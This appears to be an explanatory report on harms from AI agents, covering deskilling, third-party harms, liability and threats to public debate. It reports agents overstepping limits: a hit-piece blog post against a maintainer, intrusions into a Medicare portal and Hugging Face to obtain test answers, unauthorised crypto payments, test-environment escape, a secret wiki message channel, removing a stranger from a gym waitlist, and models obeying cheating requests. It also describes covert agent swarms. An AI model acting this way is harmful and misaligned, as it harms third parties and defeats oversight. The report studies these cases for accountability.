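Chores can involve personal judgements too. In *From Fragmentation to Integration*, Xu and Li (2026) interviewed 12 people about managing their privacy, then showed 116 Americans storyboards of nine imaginary agents that might help. The participants' three favourites were all partly or fully autonomous and dealt with information people had already shared, for example by reviewing old posts. Participants trusted the AI's accuracy more than their own efforts.

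Having an agent review old posts would clearly appeal to anyone with thousands of them. An agent that hides a photograph of a former husband and keeps one of a friend is making decisions about relationships, and a user who could not face reviewing the posts is unlikely to review the agent's choices. This risk of over-delegation is an inference, because participants judged drawings and had no working agent to delegate to.

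The three processes can reinforce one another. When an agent does a task, the user loses practice at it, and as her skill declines, she finds the agent's mistakes harder to spot. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-described beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that continued use of agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them.

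When nobody notices an agent's mistakes, its work looks successful, which gives users a reason to hand over more. They may also not notice their own skills declining. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, people did worse alone afterwards than their scores with AI suggested. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), as agents take more initiative, users can come to depend on them for judgement and action as well as emotional support.

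*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models part of this loop mathematically. Without AI, a learner with skill θ between 0 and 1 has a performance loss of (1 − θ)², which shrinks as she improves. The model compares her with an identical learner who has AI and adjusts how much she delegates over time. Delegation can reduce losses at first, but after a certain point the learner with AI may do worse than the one without. From some starting points, she ends up with low skill and permanent reliance. The model shows that this outcome is possible, but none of the experiments above followed the same people through all three processes.

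### The case for delegating

People have long given up skills when something better came along. Sharma and colleagues do not count it as disempowerment when someone who has satellite navigation can no longer navigate by the stars. Delegation also frees time for other things, which was one reason Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees gave for using AI.

The colonoscopy software has benefits that may offset any loss of skill. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial with 795 patients, reports that doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without. If the Polish loss is real and the Danish gain applies to the same doctors, they would find adenomas in more patients overall as long as they used the software in at least a third of procedures. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two countries,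 but it shows that patients are not necessarily worse off when doctors' unaided skill falls.

AI can also help people do things they could not do before. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had the software, and Xu and Li mention AI tools that help blind and partially sighted people remove private details from images. An agent could book a trip online for someone who cannot use websites, and that person may have no skill to lose. Personal conversations with AI can help too. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a randomised trial, found that one session with a purpose-built chatbot reduced people's distress.

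### When does dependence become harmful?

According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), delegation is harmless if the delegate is reliable and the person needs the lost skill only in limited situations. By this standard, delegating fare comparison is probably harmless, since a traveller whose agent fails can ask a friend or pay a little more. A doctor's loss of skill at spotting adenomas is harmless only if the detection software is nearly always available. Sharma and colleagues add that losing a skill disempowers someone only when they need it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. Working out what to say to a partner is closer to being such a skill than comparing fares is.

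An agent's reliability can change, so the user must also be able to notice when it starts to fail. Researchers could test whether users notice by planting errors in the agent's work, as Dissanayake and colleagues did. They could also measure users' skill by having them work without the agent, and ask them months later whether they still stand by the choices it made for them. A low score without the agent is not enough to show harm, because a person may have good reason never to work without it.

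Bengio and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI can affect people's thinking skills, beliefs and decisions, and that the effects vary by user and type of use. They say the lack of long-term evidence makes it hard to tell a temporary adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change, and they call the possible effects on society highly speculative.

The Polish comparison covered the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced, the attachment experiment lasted four weeks, and the fraction experiments took about 15 minutes. The Norwegian trial ran for more than three years, but its software only marks spots on a screen. None of these studies randomly assigned some people to use an agent for a year and then tested them without it. AI companies hold records that could show how individual users change, but outside researchers have little access to them. Long-term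 studies of children are especially important because a child can start relying on an agent for a task before learning to do it.

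## How do agents harm people who never agreed to deal with them?

The traveller in the earlier examples chose her agent, can tell it to ask before it pays or writes to anyone, and can stop using it. Third parties, such as the hotel clerk who answers its emails or the friend whose address is in her inbox, have none of these options.

Third parties are also less likely to notice a mistake. The traveller can check her receipt, but the clerk may not know that an AI wrote the email. People who do not know that an agent was involved cannot ask anyone to correct its mistakes.

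Developers probably hear less about these harms too. They can train a model on users' ratings, but the clerk doesn't rate the agent. If an agent gets a good price by reserving rooms at forty hotels and cancelling thirty-nine, its user may well rate it highly.

### Exposure of personal data

People who give an agent access to their files also give it access to information about others. A traveller's inbox might contain emails about her mother's illness. If she asks the agent to book a ground-floor room for her mother, it may tell the hotel about the illness. The agent has done its job without any security breach, but the mother never agreed to share that information.

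Agents can also combine facts that are already public. A reused username, an old photograph and a comment about a street may reveal little separately, but together they can show where someone lives. Most people have relied on nobody spending hours making these connections, but an agent can make them with little human effort.

In other cases, an agent publishes material it should have kept private. Mills (2026) reports in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online. These users were OpenAI's customers, but the agents were not acting for them. The harm depends less on the number of images than on what they showed and who copied them. Deleting the originals would not remove copies other people had made.

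### Unfair decisions about job applicants

A job applicant chooses an employer but not the software the employer uses to sort applications. That software can treat groups unfairly even if nobody designed it to. If a developer trains a model on an employer's current staff, most of whom are young white men, the model may learn to favour applications that resemble theirs. Removing age and race from the data does not solve the problem, because a graduation year suggests someone's age and the name of a college can suggest race.

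*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in federal court in California, is testing whether a company that supplies AI hiring software can be held responsible for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI hiring tools and was rejected every time. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that some rejections came within hours and question whether a person reviewed the applications. They also argue that Morehouse College, which appears on Mobley's CV, could have indicated his race. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools assess qualifications.

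The judge rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but let the case continue on a theory of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action* explains that she relied on the allegation that Workday used one system to score or screen them all.

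HR Dive reports that Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law does not give job applicants this kind of protection. The judge let the claims proceed, and Law360's case log, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, shows that in July 2026 she refused to allow an immediate appeal. None of these rulings is evidence of bias. Bussing points out in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss decides whether the plaintiffs would have a legal claim if everything they alleged were true.

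In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that each employer makes its own decisions and chooses which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

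The argument about missing evidence shows how hard it is for a third party to prove this kind of harm. An applicant who is rejected or hears nothing cannot tell whether the employer had switched on a scoring feature. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes at 112 employers that used a challenged feature and nearly 500 that did not. This comparison cannot show whether the features changed anyone's chances, because people who sue over rejections will report rejections from both kinds of employer.

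The plaintiffs' evidence has a similar weakness. According to testimony they cite, employers received over 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made over 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Most applications therefore fail, and even a hundred rejections do not prove bias. A better test would compare the results of similarly qualified older and younger applicants, both at employers that had the features on and at employers that had them off. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include ages.

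The challenged features are also simpler than agents. One compares a CV with a job advertisement, another measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and a third finds past applicants for recruiters. An agent could also rank the candidates, then write and send the rejections. Even if a recruiter had to approve each step, they might simply follow the ranking because of automation bias. One flawed product could also repeat its error at many employers.

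### An attack on a volunteer's reputation

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free chart-drawing library for the Python programming language. People download the library about 130 million times a month. Part of his work is deciding which proposed changes to accept. In February 2026 he rejected a change from an agent named MJ Rathbun. The project required that a human understand each contribution, and Shambaugh had set this task aside to help new programmers learn.

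The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words on its blog, attacking Shambaugh by name. He says in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had researched his earlier contributions and searched the web for personal information. In the post, the agent accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, speculated that he felt threatened, and presented invented details as facts. It later posted an apology, but the original post stayed online.

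Shambaugh could not find out who was responsible. The agent used OpenClaw, free software that people run on their own computers, so no AI company could simply switch it off. Its operator came forward anonymously, and only after six days.

According to the operator, the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the changes and blog about its work. The operator had told it to answer comments without asking first, in messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. After the agent reported criticism, the operator told it only to "act more professional" and left it running.

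A file that set the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions for the agent not to back down when it was right. It also included instructions not to be offensive or leak private information. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared, so it is unclear how much of the personality the operator chose.

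Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. As evidence of autonomy, he cites 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them. But no outsider has full logs of what the operator told the agent, and the operator's account could be false. Even if it is true, a person had set up a public blog for the agent and removed the approval step that could have stopped the post.

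The damage is hard to measure. Shambaugh wrote that he could cope with a blog post, but worried about people with more to hide or less ability to respond. He informally estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. The technology news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to him that AI had fabricated. It admitted this and withdrew the article, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. A dispute over a minor code change had led two separate sources to publish false statements about him in little more than a few days.

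### Intrusion into other people's systems

An agent can also harm third parties by entering computer systems without permission. A human researcher who cannot get data from a website will usually ask for access or look elsewhere. An agent may keep trying, especially if its training rewarded it for finishing tasks and did not penalise the methods it used. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), says that if the program that scores a model does not detect successful cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time.

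In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending, a task that did not require a break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

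The immediate damage appears to have been small. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI, whose agent had caused the breach, told the Australian authorities that its own review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or passwords, or deleted any data. The agency's staff still had to investigate.

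| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff noticed the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials had learned of it | 92 |

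OpenAI therefore had a record of the breach for at least 29 days before it told the agency. It sent the message to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The government announced the breach publicly on 24 September, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026). But the government itself took nine days to pass the news from the agency's inbox to his office.

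OpenAI began publishing reports of similar cases under a new disclosure framework in September 2026. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first six. By 16 October, OpenAI had listed 19 cases. Most were from May or June, and OpenAI had generally found or disclosed them months later.

In one of these cases, Forlini reports, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. In another, on 26 June, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September. In both cases the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was ethical or permitted, but the model went ahead. OpenAI says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and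 extended its monitoring.

Other developers have had similar incidents. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' working systems in three incidents, one of which went undetected for months. A Meta model breached another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to an internal test. These cases arose during development or testing, so an agent can affect third parties before its public release.

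### What incident collections show about frequency

Collections of incidents can show that a type of harm has happened and help explain how. They are much weaker evidence of how often it happens, partly because someone has to notice and report each case. Shambaugh knew that an agent had attacked him and could say so on his blog, but an applicant whom software has unfairly rejected may never find out.

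The AI Incident Database, a public collection built from published reports, includes Shambaugh's case in *Report 6871* (2026). The title says the agent "allegedly" published the post, and the report reproduces his own account. Such an entry makes a case easier to find but does not independently confirm it.

Collections can also include events that have harmed nobody. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that covers both incidents and hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), which has an AI-written summary, records a company's warning about its future products. Counting every entry as a harm would overstate the total.

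*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven choices that shape a reporting system, including who reports, which types of incident qualify, whether an event must have caused harm, and whether reporting is compulsory. Systems that differ in these respects could produce very different totals from the same events.

OpenAI's public list had 19 cases in October, but Mills reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in September. Many of these episodes came from tests, some of which were designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm. For example, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it could not finish the task any other way. That rate cannot be applied to agents doing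 ordinary tasks such as booking hotels.

Calculating a rate also requires counting everything agents did, including the times nothing went wrong. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs, but those runs do not represent ordinary use. The concentration of cases in May and June could reflect the models and tests OpenAI was running then, or where its reviewers looked, rather than a general peak in misbehaviour.

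Some incidents affect strangers but don't clearly fall under reporting rules. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the agents used the wiki as a message board and that OpenAI said nothing publicly for weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the European code of practice OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that this incident was not clearly either. At that time, OpenAI was still notifying other parties its models had affected less significantly, according to SiliconANGLE.

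## Who is responsible when an agent causes harm?

Even when harm comes to light, the victim may not know whom to ask for compensation. AI systems have no legal status, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out, so any compensation has to come from the people and companies behind the agent. There are usually several, and each may have caused only part of the harm. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) calls this the "many hands problem", an old term that also applies to other computer systems.

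### A lost place on a gym's waiting list

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported a case with only a few parties. A man it called Andrew used OpenClaw, the free software behind the attack on Shambaugh, with one of Anthropic's Claude models. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, he asked the agent to book his morning classes, and it bypassed the gym's limits to reserve them months ahead. When he then asked if it could move him up a waiting list, the agent removed the person in first place, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. He asked it to put the person back, but it could not.

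The booking software apparently did not check whether someone cancelling a place was allowed to. The story comes from Andrew himself, and some readers doubted it because he works for a company that sells AI products. But the case is simple enough to show what each party knew and could have done. Andrew was both deployer and user because he set up the agent for himself. If the gym had offered the agent to its members, the gym would have been the deployer.

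| Party | What it probably knew | What it could control | What the victim might allege |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, the model developer | That its models could break into computer systems, but nothing about this gym | Whether the model refuses to tamper with other people's bookings | Careless training or testing, or a defective product |
| OpenClaw's makers, the agent developer | That users give the agent wide access | Default permissions and requests for approval | Careless design, or a defective product |
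| Andrew, the deployer and user | What he had asked for, and perhaps that the agent had already got round the booking limits | The agent's access, instructions and supervision | Careless instructions or supervision |
| The maker of the booking software | How its software handled cancellations | The missing check | Careless security, or a defective product |

The claims in the last column are possibilities, and their chances of success would vary by country. Each party could also blame another. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that any similar software could have done the same, and that the latest models usually refuse. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, noted in its advice on the case that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal (ASD, 2026).

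### Why unclear responsibility is a harm in itself

According to Kolt, liability serves to compensate victims and to give companies and users a reason to be careful. Unclear responsibility undermines both. If the lost class was worth 30 dollars, finding out which of four parties to sue would cost the victim far more, so the victim would probably give up. If agents did the same to 100,000 people, the total loss would be 3 million dollars. A developer that could prevent it for 1 million dollars would save money by doing nothing, unless someone could make it pay for the loss.

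The United States is relying heavily on this incentive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules. That approach works only if victims can identify someone to sue and have a realistic chance of winning.

Ramakrishnan argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that the threat of lawsuits may also discourage developers of the most advanced models from investigating and disclosing risks. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments or independent experts need to check developers' work before harm occurs. If a developer tests for queue-jumping and detects it, the test results are evidence that the developer knew of the danger. The objection is therefore strongest where liability depends on what a company knew, because ignorance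 is then a partial defence.

### Agency law

Agency law governs people who act for others, such as employees and lawyers, and can hold an employer responsible for what an employee does at work. Kolt uses its rules as a guide to AI agents but does not claim that they apply directly, because American agency law requires an agent to be a person or an organisation with legal capacity.

Under those rules, a principal is liable for wrongs the agent commits within its actual authority and for wrongs the principal later approves (ratifies). Andrew wanted to overtake other people on the list but had not told the agent to remove anyone, so it is debatable whether the agent had actual authority to do so. He clearly did not ratify the removal, because he tried to reverse it.

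A principal is also liable for carelessness in selecting, supervising or controlling an agent. This rule fits the gym case better, especially if Andrew knew that the agent had already bypassed the booking limits when he asked it for more. But it covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits systems whose behaviour is hard to predict.

Under agency law, a principal's liability depends on how much control the principal has, so the main danger in copying it is that users could be less liable for more autonomous agents. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that operators could escape liability by failing to control their programs. Andrew would have a stronger defence in court if he had switched off every request for approval, although that would make another incident more likely.

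An employee who deleted a customer's booking might fear dismissal, but an AI agent has no wages to lose, so a penalty helps only if it reaches someone who can change the agent or its surroundings. Kolt suggests dividing liability by who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. In the gym case, these criteria point to different parties. The maker of the booking software could probably have prevented the harm most easily, by adding one check, but Anthropic has far more money and can change the behaviour of every agent that runs on its models.

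Agency law matters for contracts too. A traveller whose agent accepts a hotel's terms is not necessarily bound by them. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, that will probably depend on how much authority she gave the agent and whether the way she set it up led the hotel to rely on it. It remains unsettled whether she can consent to terms that only her agent has seen.

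### Negligence

To prove negligence, a victim normally has to show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and caused a loss as a result. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI largely fits traditional tort law, the law of civil wrongs. He proposes targeted refinements instead of an overhaul, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. The booking software supports his view, because a missing permission check is an ordinary security failure whether a human or an agent exploits it.

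A claim against Anthropic would be harder. The law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers liable without fault if they see AI as socially useful. The victim would then have to show that the company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding the model. But the industry is still working out what reasonable care means. Interface, a think tank, adds that agents' unpredictability makes it hard to show that anyone could have prevented a harm.

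Another law professor, Anat Lior, makes a more optimistic argument in Axios, that a court can infer fault when a driverless car runs a red light without examining its software. When an agent deletes a stranger's booking, the deletion is similar evidence that something went wrong, but it doesn't show which of the four parties was at fault. Foreseeability should become easier to prove, because a developer can hardly call such tampering unimaginable after the Australian government has published a warning about it.

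Criminal law is poorly suited to assigning responsibility for harm caused by agents. For example, the main American hacking law requires intent, which is difficult to establish when no person chose to break in. The law professor Gabriel Weil, whom Stanciuc quotes, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and nobody would be liable.

### Strict product liability

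Under strict liability, a manufacturer has to pay for damage caused by a defect in its product, even if it took reasonable care. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly applies this rule to software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

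The directive would not have helped the person on the waiting list, even if the gym had been in the EU. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses or a missed class. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could include OpenClaw but not a model that Anthropic sells. A family whose agent deleted their photographs would have a better claim, but they would still need to link the loss to a defect in a particular product. The developers of the model and the agent might blame each other.

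The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in other cases, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, and Benifei argues for a new European approach.

Model developers may be the hardest to hold liable. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) says that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for developers. One likely gap is harm during testing and internal use, because product liability covers products that companies have put on the market. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal, for example, was working inside OpenAI. Another gap arises when a different company turns the model into an agent. The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers, and Srinivasan (2026)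 notes that this leaves gaps when an agent behaves in ways its original designers did not anticipate.

American legislators have proposed two answers, according to Stanciuc. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. The person on the waiting list would need evidence about Anthropic's safeguards under the Senate bill, but probably not under Trahan's draft.

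### The view that an agent is only a tool

Some writers argue that an agent's autonomy does not reduce anyone's responsibility. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step. Philosophers who follow Kant use it for a being that can choose its own moral principles. No current AI system is autonomous in Kant's sense, so "the agent decided" does not adequately explain a failure. People chose how to train the agent, what permissions to give it and where to use it.

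A Canadian tribunal reached a similar conclusion in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. It rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). California has gone further by statute. Srinivasan explains that, since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that it caused the harm autonomously.

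In both court cases, one company ran the system and presented its answers to the public, so the judges did not have to divide the blame. The gym case is harder because treating the agent as only a tool would stop Andrew and Anthropic from blaming it, but would not settle which of them should pay, or how much. Medsker and Virmani acknowledge that no single party controls every link in the chain. The California law likewise removes one excuse without making any particular defendant liable.

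The Institute for Law & AI proposes giving agents legal duties but no rights, so that a court could find that an agent had broken the law. This would help with the gap Weil describes, but it would not compensate anyone by itself, since an agent without property has nothing to pay with.

### Why vague goals make cheating easier

Andrew asked whether the agent could move him up the list but did not say how. Such vagueness may be innocent, but it can also let people benefit from conduct they would not openly request. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in a series of experiments, published in *Nature* as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025).

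In the first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could make more by lying. Some reported the results themselves, and the rest instructed a simple program to do it. The researchers varied how people gave their instructions.

| Who reported, and how people instructed the program | What participants did | Honest participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
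| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A program following rules | Specified which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose examples that were honest, partly dishonest or completely dishonest | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment let people choose whether to delegate, and the rates among those who did were almost the same. The researchers' explanation is that people feel bad about lying because they do not like to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit does not have to spell out the lie, as they would by writing "if the die shows one, report six". They can leave the method to the program and claim not to have asked for a lie.

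The 15% figure needs some caution because only the most accurate of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. Even a small turn towards profit counted as partial cheating. However, full cheating also became more likely, so the scoring does not explain the whole effect.

The results were less alarming when people wrote instructions in ordinary language, which is how they usually instruct today's agents. When 390 people wrote instructions for the die task, about a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly the same as with explicit rules. They did not reliably ask for more cheating from machines than from humans. In a second task, people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

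The larger difference was in obedience. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to other people and to four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3). Humans carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. Adding a ban on the specific lie to the end of the user's instructions was the most effective way to reduce the models' cheating, whereas a general reminder about fairness often failed. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may comply at different rates.

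Delegating to a machine can therefore remove two checks on dishonesty: the principal's reluctance to ask for it and the human employee's refusal to do it. Basing liability only on what the principal said would reward people for giving vague instructions. If they had a duty to supervise the agent, they would gain less from not knowing its methods.

### Does human approval restore responsibility?

Having a person approve important actions seems to be one solution, and ASD recommended it after the gym incident. If the agent had asked Andrew, "Shall I remove another customer from the list?", he would have had a real choice. Saying yes would have made him responsible, and he could no longer have claimed not to have known how the agent would do it. The experiments on cheating suggest that some people would refuse if asked this directly.

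But the agent could instead have shown Andrew a line of code meant for the booking system. He might have approved it without realising that it affected anyone else. His approval would then show that he trusted the agent, but not that he had agreed to the harm.

Approval also becomes less meaningful as the number of requests grows. An office worker who must approve 400 actions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, without a break. The programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues had only six small tasks each and still missed most of the hidden faults. Kolt concludes that human oversight is not enough on its own. He cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who see a basic contradiction in asking humans to monitor systems meant to outperform them.

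If an agent asks a worker to approve 400 actions and one of them harms someone, the company can show that she approved it. She may have had no say in the number of requests, the information on her screen or the time she was given. Medsker and Virmani argue that calling a system autonomous hides the people whose corrections keep it reliable, while exposing them to liability. Blaming the worker would also do little to prevent similar harm, because her replacement would face the same 400 requests.

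The law can avoid this result. According to interface, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act moves liability from a vehicle's human occupant to its manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle is sufficiently autonomous. A similar rule for agents could hold reviewers responsible only if they could tell what an action would do to other people and had the time and authority to stop it. Companies could test this by adding harmful requests to the review queue in a safe environment. If most reviewers approved them, it would be hard to justify blaming one worker for missing a real one.

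## How could agents weaken trust in public debate and institutions?

Public bodies, newspapers and voters could receive more agent-written material than they can properly judge. An agent can write a letter to a council in seconds, while an official needs several minutes to read it. People who cannot tell which letters, posts and recordings are genuine may stop trusting any of them.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, March 2026), a working paper led from the University of Toronto, describes government as a loop. Citizens give input by voting, petitioning and commenting on plans. Institutions turn this input into decisions and then give feedback, such as published rulings and explanations, which people use to object or to decide what to ask for next. The paper identifies seven ways in which AI could weaken this loop.

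| Where it acts | Threat | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public debate | Belief homogenisation | People who rely on similar models describe issues in the same few ways |
| Public debate | Belief reinforcement | Assistants that remember and please their users make existing views harder to revise |
| Processing | Congested bureaucracy | Cheap submissions exceed what staff can read |
| Processing | Epistemic flood | Plausible content appears faster than anyone can check and correct it |
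| Accountability | Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct how an AI system reached an official decision |
| Accountability | Normative centralisation | Governments that buy a model also import its developer's values |
| The whole loop | Power concentration | Institutions depend less on citizens and more on a few AI providers |

The paper argues that all seven are already visible to some degree, although many of its examples involve chatbots, deepfakes or older software rather than agents. Improving how models behave would remove only some of the danger. Preventing a model from imitating a politician's voice stops one kind of fraud, but a million polite and accurate letters written by agents can still overwhelm the office that has to read them.

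### One operator posing as many people

Suppose a town's online forum has 200 active members, of whom 120 support a plan for a homeless shelter and 80 oppose it. An opponent sets up 100 agents, each with its own name, history and writing style. For months they post about pets and recipes. When the council announces a vote, each agent posts a differently worded message expressing doubts about the shelter. Support on the forum now appears to be 40% instead of 60%. If 30 supporters then keep quiet, apparent support falls to 33%.

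Agents could distort people's sense of what most others believe. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert, reports that some participants at a symposium in Oxford in the summer of 2025 thought this was a more realistic danger than personalised persuasion. People may hide an opinion that seems unpopular, or join a side that seems certain to win. Agents could create these impressions without saying anything false, so a fact-checker would have nothing to correct.

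Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call a group of agents like this a malicious AI swarm (*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026). By their definition, the agents have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages, so platforms could find them by looking for accounts that behaved suspiciously alike. Agents that each write differently and post at different times are harder to catch. A stricter detector would mistakenly flag more real campaigners, because they tend to post in bursts about the same subject.

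### A consultation with a hundred times as many letters

Suppose a city asks for comments on closing a street to cars. It normally receives 500 submissions, and an official takes 12 minutes to read and summarise each one. A team of four, each working 35 hours a week, can finish those 100 hours of work in under a week. This time the city receives 50,000 submissions. The same team would need about 71 weeks to read and summarise them, but the council has to decide within eight weeks.

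In eight weeks, the team could read 5,600 submissions properly or spend 81 seconds on each of the 50,000. If residents wrote 500 of the 50,000 and a property company's agents wrote the rest, a random sample of 5,600 would include only about 56 submissions from residents.

Software that detects AI-written text could help. If it caught 95% of the agents' letters and wrongly rejected 5% of the residents', the team would have 2,950 letters left, which it could read in just over four weeks. But agents would still have written about five in six of those, and the council would have thrown out 25 residents' letters. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that paraphrasing and light editing make detectors less accurate, so real ones may do worse.

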